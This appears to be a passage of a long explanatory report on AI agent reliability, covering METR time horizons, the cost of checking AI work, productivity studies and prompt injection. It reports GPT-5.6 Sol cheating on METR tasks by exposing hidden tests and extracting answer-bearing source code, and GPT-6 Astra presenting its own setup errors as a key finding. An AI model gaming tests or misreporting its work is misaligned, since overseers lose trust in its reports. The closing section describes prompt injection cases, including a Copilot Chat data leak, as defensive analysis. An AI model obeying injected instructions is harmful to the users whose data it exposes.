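The best-known measurements are the time horizons published by METR, a research nonprofit. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can grade them automatically. METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the influence of one very slow attempt. It then runs the agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating. Finally, it fits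 a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. A more able agent has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. At the 50% horizon, p = 0.5, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve, at p = 0.8.

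The human times are a weak point. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises them by 28% to 47%. But the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth trend is much firmer than the horizon of any one model. (One bias could still affect the trend: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.)

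The people METR hires also come to each task without any background, like a new employee. Somebody who already knows the code might need far less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do a task that takes that person two hours.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

METR last added a model to this series in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, gives these horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

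| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 186 min (96–402 min) | 5.6 |

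Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of four to ten. It can also change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance, but a company that needs 80% reliability has no reason in these results to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 for its longer 50% horizon.

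None of these numbers is precise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, supports the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but says she doesn't take the specific figure literally. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, which include the Mythos figure, are unreliable on this set of tasks. Developers have released stronger models since May.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

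An airline would want a success rate far above 80%. In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for each minute the task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of going wrong, however much of the task it has already done.

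If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, a task twice as long amounts to two such tasks in a row, and its chance is 25%. For three times the length, it is 12.5%. In general, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, with h as the half-life. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon for that rate, t = h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

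Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence for the compounding picture, in which a long task is a chain of smaller ones and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. This picture also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

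Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, the standard next step up in complexity. With h still standing for the 50% horizon, it can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. When k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. Newer models had much longer horizons than older ones but about the same k. For people, k was about 0.37.

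The two formulas give very different answers for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With the Weibull curve, the horizon for success rate p is h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k).

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

For tasks longer than 12 hours, the Weibull curve predicts a higher success rate than a constant hazard does. For a 48-hour task, it predicts that the agent would succeed 20% of the time rather than 6%. But most of the work a business would hand over without checking consists of short tasks, for which the Weibull curve predicts a much lower success rate than a constant hazard does.

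METR's figures for recent models fit the Weibull curve better than a constant hazard. A constant hazard implies that the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but all six models in the earlier table have higher ratios. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies a ratio of 6.6, and four of the six models have ratios between 5.4 and 6.3. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its 80% horizon of 70 minutes is shorter than either formula predicts, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include the Weibull figure.

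These ratios also suggest how long users might wait for reliable agents. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At the same doubling rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon if the hazard is constant, or about 3.7 years after it if k = 0.6. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but nobody has measured the growth of a 99% horizon.

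### Tasks an agent always or never completes

METR's data record whether an agent passed tasks of various lengths, not when it went wrong in the ones it failed. A falling hazard rate in these data is therefore not direct evidence that agents make fewer mistakes, or catch more of them, as a task goes on.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the agent does not change as it works. Suppose that half the tasks carry a 1% chance of failure for each hour of work and the other half a 50% chance. The agent then fails in about 26% of all tasks during the first hour, but in only about 1% of the surviving tasks during the eleventh hour, because nearly all the tasks that survive that long are easy. If the hard half were impossible, those failures would all come at once and the apparent fall in the hazard would be steeper still. Ord pointed out this effect in his first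 article.

METR's results for GPT-5 make such a mixture look likely. METR's tests included tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, six runs per task would have given mixed results on about 97% of the tasks.

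So a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean that any given two-hour task has a 50% chance of success. This is mostly good news for users, who can learn to avoid failures that repeat, such as the first airline agent's group bookings. Developers need to know how much of the falling hazard comes from the mixture, because that affects whether they should study how agents become steadier during a task or what the tasks beyond their ability have in common.

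The comparison with people is uncertain for a similar reason. METR's human results combine many people of different ability, which would lower k even if each person had a constant hazard rate. The lower human k may therefore be weak evidence of how well people recover from mistakes. A human k of 0.37 would also imply, implausibly, that a person with a 12-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of about half a second.

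### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two are close in the middle, where METR has most of its useful data, and far apart at the ends. According to Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

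Another set of tasks gives the same impression. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested models on a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. It compared exponential decay with METR's method, and the two ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. However, we can't tell from results at a 50% success rate which curve to trust at 99%.

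Even assuming a logistic curve, the 99% horizon depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 through its 50% horizon of 12 hours and its 80% horizon of 70 minutes gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. If the 80% horizon were 27 minutes, the bottom of its confidence interval, the 99% horizon would be under a second. If it were 170 minutes, the top of the interval, the 99% horizon would be six minutes.

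These differences would matter a great deal to a company with many short tasks. Suppose its agent has a 12-hour horizon and attempts 1,000 tasks a day that would each take a person five minutes. A constant hazard predicts about 5 failures a day, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts about 35, and METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts about 49. The company could find out which is right within a day or two by checking the results, which would be much better evidence than any of the three curves.

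METR has considered measuring a 99% horizon and gives several reasons for not doing so. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. By the rule of three used earlier for severe failures, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, all on tasks of similar length. Six runs of one task are far from independent, as the GPT-5 results show, so METR might need close to 300 different tasks at a single length, more than the 228 in its whole collection.

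Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in 50 has a broken grader that rejects correct answers, no agent can score above 98%, however reliable it is. When METR revised its original 170 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily cheat, or the scoring had errors. A few such tasks hardly affect a 50% horizon but could determine a 99% one.

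Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans with a flexible curve, and fitted it to 26 models. They found that difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do three-minute tasks can therefore do most half-hour ones, and going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because an agent's success rate barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a tiny increase in the required rate could cut its horizon from half an hour to two minutes.

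### Why long tasks are getting harder to measure

Agents now complete most of METR's tasks, which leaves few that are hard enough to measure the strongest agents. *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The revision alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a model's horizon at that length can depend on a handful of tasks whose difficulty was estimated.

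METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model exposed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

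METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

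The estimates differ so much because a run in which the agent steals the answer doesn't show whether it could have done the work. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate the agent's ability, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. The lowest estimate is still the most relevant to a user who wants the work done, since a program that passes its tests by cheating may be useless for anything else. That user also lacks the reviewers METR has to look for cheating. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes, which a user would have accepted without a review.

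METR has since built a new collection of tasks, which includes some much longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks that software can check.

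Models do less well when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving here too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A grader can't simply run a test to see whether a research plan was good, and people may disagree.

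Models may handle much shorter tasks in ordinary work than their benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. At a ratio of 33, a model predicted to complete 40-hour tasks 80% of the time would reach that rate in real work only on tasks of up to about an hour and a quarter.

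Those ratios compare company data with extrapolated horizons rather than horizons METR measured for the same models, so the extrapolation may account for some of the gap. The direction of the gap is more credible than its size. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

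## The cost of checking and correcting AI work

Most of METR's tasks come with software that can grade an answer in seconds. In ordinary work, a person usually has to check the AI's output, and the time spent checking reduces whatever time the AI saves.

Consider a task that takes a person 60 minutes. Instructing an AI to do it takes 5 minutes, and checking the result takes 15. When the result is wrong, the person throws it away and does the task by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability p and the person catches every failure, the average time in minutes is

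20 + 60(1 − p)

If a person redoes the AI's failed work by hand, the break-even success rate is the time spent on instructing and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a 60-minute task that takes 20 minutes to explain and check, that rate is one third, so an AI that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. For a ten-hour task that takes an hour to explain and check, it is only 10%.

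Checkers miss things, though. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the checker misses a fifth of its failures, and each missed failure costs 20 hours to put right. The average time is then

20 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 1,200) = 48.8 minutes

With perfect checking, the average time per task would be 26 minutes. Missed failures occur in only 2% of tasks but account for about half of the 49-minute average. If nobody checks, the average is 5 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 125 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

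The model is biased against the AI because it leaves out human mistakes. If someone working alone lost 20 hours to a mistake on 2% of tasks, the average time to do a task by hand would be 84 minutes. The model also counts failed work as worthless. If the person could repair every failure in 20 minutes, the AI would save time even if it never got a task completely right.

Failed AI work is sometimes worthless. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from data he supplied, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The result was readable but had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch, so the time he had spent on comments was wasted.

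A better AI can even make things worse if its users check its work less carefully. If the success rate rose from 90% to 95%, but the checker began to miss three failures in five instead of one in five, the average time would rise from 49 minutes to 57. The remaining failures may also be harder to spot. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They probably also take longer to check for.

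### Augmentation and automation

The table shows the success rate an AI needs for augmentation, where someone checks its work, and for automation, where nobody does. The other numbers are as before:

| Cost of a missed failure | Checked AI beats working by hand | Unchecked AI beats working by hand | Unchecked AI beats checked AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 44% | 54% | 69% |
| 20 hours | 86% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
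| 200 hours | 98.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

When a missed failure wastes 20 hours, an AI with a 90% success rate is a useful assistant, but its failure rate has to fall from 10% to 1.6% before it makes sense to stop checking its work. People may therefore need to keep checking an AI's work long after it becomes useful. When failures do little harm, as in sorting holiday photographs, unchecked use makes sense much earlier.

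Companies can also review only part of the work, such as tasks on which the AI reports low confidence. But where mistakes are expensive, many keep a person at the end of the process. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives two examples. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the power grid, but engineers review the results and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, a credit memo may pass through 70 to 80 specialised agents, and staff remain responsible for the final analysis.

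### Earning autonomy in Utah

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026) describes a pilot that moves from augmentation towards automation in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review every decision afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

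In the first stage, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it, but in the second, the physician can only correct it afterwards. A small weekly sample will miss most individual mistakes, but it can still reveal a rising error rate, for example after a change to the model.

The numbers of patients are small. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would show that it is probably below 0.6%. That evidence would be much too weak for a drug that could kill someone. But Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. Utah was already letting another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, which is a simpler job because the patient is already taking the drug.

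### When checking is cheap

An AI that succeeds on 1% of its attempts sounds useless. But if attempts are cheap and a program can recognise a correct answer without fail, the user can run 300 attempts and keep one that passes. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. (Each attempt must really have a 1% chance. If the task is beyond the AI, 300 attempts will fail as surely as one.)

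The checker has to be far more reliable than the AI. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the failed attempts, then out of 300 attempts it would accept about three right answers and three wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart. For 99% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

Mathematical proof comes closest to this ideal. Proof-checking software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the author's reliability doesn't matter. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic's new model produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People can trust such a proof without reading it line by line, but someone still has to check that the statement at the top means what the user intended, because the software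 can't.

The same method works for software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software because they required so much human labour. An AI's failed attempts at a proof do not weaken the guarantee provided by the finished one.

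The guarantees are narrow, however. For one library, written for RISC-V processors, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program with no memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer.

### Work without a dependable checker

Most programmers rely on tests, which cover only some of the inputs a program will receive and which agents can sometimes cheat. Much other work can't be checked even this way, since no program can establish that an article is clear, that an experiment is worth running or that a landlord has received good advice. Sometimes people learn whether the work was good too late for it to help. A research direction, for example, may take years to fail.

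Models also tend to be weaker at such work, so checking is often most needed where it takes the most effort. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Checking is also harder when an AI system acts in the world. An airline can't issue 300 refunds for the same request and keep the correct one, so the checker has to examine each proposed refund before the airline pays it. The checker can do this only if everything that makes the refund right or wrong is visible beforehand.

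### Freelance projects and AI judges

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried using a second AI model in place of human checkers on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark it developed with the data company Scale AI. The index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

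Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that when the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%. Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has replaced with newer versions.

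Part of the increase may come from the test setup. The newer agents had stronger scaffolds, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5). A separate critic agent also reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own output.

A score of 15.8% means that a client would reject about five projects out of six. Trying the AI first could still be worthwhile for a long project that is quick to inspect. A client who hires a freelancer has to write instructions anyway, so the attempt adds the AI's fee, a delay and one more inspection. But the client can't guess from a project's length whether the AI will manage it because, unlike on METR's tasks, success on the index doesn't fall as the human working time rises. The models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they take minutes to finish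 some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

The AI judge opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it matched human verdicts on four older models. It then badly overrated newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
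| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed, and 56% of the Opus 4.8 ones. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may help a developer compare two versions. But a company that used it to decide what to send to clients would mostly send bad work.

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of a 3D model. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, and it made the attractive picture separately with an image generator. A checker has to open the 3D file and examine it to catch this. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating professional software is among the weakest skills of today's agents, so an AI checker shares this weakness with the agents it grades.

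### Epoch AI's own work

AI systems can score highly on realistic tasks without a matching effect on the economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models of 2025 were approaching experts in the quality of their work. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts, but AI's economic effects remained muted.

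Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It attempted each task once, without human help.

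In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The researchers stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise the work on every one of those tasks if an employee submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones.

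One of the mistakes was the kind that makes checking time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusions could easily have believed it, because finding the error meant looking at how the experiment had been set up.

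For one simple task, making basic charts, AI already saves more effort than checking and correcting its work takes. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it. It probably helped that a person can usually see at a glance whether a basic chart is acceptable.

In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's employee standard. The October test was small, and Epoch set the standards itself. Allowing only one attempt without feedback is also stricter than most users would be. That is the right test for automation, but a model that fails it may still be a good assistant.

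### Whether AI makes people faster

METR's trials measure the total time a task takes, including instructing the AI and correcting its work. In the first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average.

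That result is for tools that are now almost two years old. A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. These choices removed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. Developers also had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

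METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the choice of tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI. The task also suits AI well, because anyone can check the result by timing the program.

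The same caution applies to a larger METR study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

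### What workers and companies report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but isn't very important to the project.

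Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the public results of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

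Companies give more weight to failures in their accounts. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey for the technology site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed within the previous year. The figure shows that such failures are widespread, but not how often they happen, because a company with one failure in a million requests counts the same as one with a failure every day.

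The survey also asked whether agents could change live systems based on automated tests, without human approval. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, 56% already allowed this for some changes or were working towards it, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

One month's change is weak evidence. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even in a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and this sample wasn't random because VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part. The July and August groups were also different people. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, although the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

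Still, the importance of human review is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that most of the deployed systems they studied relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, human review was the most common answer, at 30%, slightly ahead of tools for monitoring live systems.

### Failures with other causes

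AI projects can disappoint for reasons other than an unreliable model. According to Lorica, the energy research company Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trial projects had never reached widespread deployment, but that figure alone doesn't explain why. A company may drop a project because its data is in poor condition, nobody has written down how the work is done, or the agent can't connect to an old software system. Others drop projects that cost too much or have no agreed purpose.

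Much of the work behind successful agents therefore has little to do with the model. Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years merging customer records and replacing separate systems before it launched an agent to help fans. The Dutch retailer HEMA built its assistant on a catalogue of its internal systems that it had maintained for years. (Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from the companies involved or their suppliers.)

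A company deciding how to improve a product needs to know whether its errors come from the model or from the information the model is given. Suppose an airline's agent gives 100 wrong answers a day, 60 of them because the fare rules in the database are out of date. A new model that makes half as many mistakes of its own would reduce the total only to 80, whereas correcting the database would reduce it to 40. The company can separate the causes by giving a sample of the failed requests to a competent new employee with the same records and instructions. If the employee gets them wrong too, a better model probably won't help.

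## Security as a condition of use

An average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can look for a request that fails and keep sending it. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Repeated attempts help when success is easy to recognise, as in the search for proofs, and a thief can easily tell whether the money has arrived. The airline needs its agent to resist all k attempts, as in pass^k, because the attacker needs only one to work, as in pass@k.

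The airline also cannot limit this risk by counting clean test runs, as it can for accidents, because an attacker deliberately makes real use different from the tests. Someone who discovers an attack that works on a popular assistant can then try it on everybody who uses that assistant.

Inconsistent agents are easier to exploit. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser, Kapoor and others sent to the US government, gives the example of an agent that approves a refund on three out of five identical attempts. A customer who is not entitled to the refund can keep asking, and has a 94% chance of getting it within three requests. The Princeton researchers therefore count unreliable behaviour as a security problem even when nobody has tampered with the agent.

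### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, compares prompt injection with an older attack called SQL injection to explain why prompt injection is so hard to prevent.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as their name, the database may run part of the "name" as a command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a gap in it and the database treats whatever fills the gap as data, even if it looks like a command.

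A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV includes an instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions, or mark which text came from outside, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow them and don't rule it out.

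David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges, such as access to a payroll, on the outsider's behalf. He advises companies to assume the model will sometimes be fooled, to use ordinary software to restrict what it can do, and to keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is too high. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

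Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, take a more hopeful lesson from the same history. They argue that better structure cured SQL injection, rather than better detection of malicious text, and that engineers can build a comparable structure around a language model. They differ little in practice from David C, who recommends the same kind of structure and also doesn't expect the model itself to supply the boundary.

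### Private data, outside content and the power to act

How much harm an injection can do depends on what the agent has access to. An agent that summarises public web pages reads plenty of untrusted text, but an attacker who takes it over gains little more than a false summary. An agent that searches a company's private files and reads nothing from outside gives an attacker no way in. The danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and some means of sending information out. The programmer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name in 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". (If the agent can make payments or delete files, untrusted content alone is enough to cause serious harm, whether or not there is anything to steal.)

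In August 2025, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, turned off images in its assistant, Copilot Chat, after a researcher showed that the assistant could be made to leak private code and login keys. Copilot Chat answers questions about code and can see whatever the programmer asking can see. In the demonstration, it read text that an outsider had attached to a proposed change, and the data was sent out through images it could show in its replies. The researcher's company, Legit Security, reported the finding in October.

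Copilot had to keep its access to the private code and the proposed changes, since programmers use it to ask about them. Images were the easiest feature to give up. An email assistant has no feature as easy to give up, because it is hardly worth having if it can't read the user's messages, can't read strangers' messages or can't reply.

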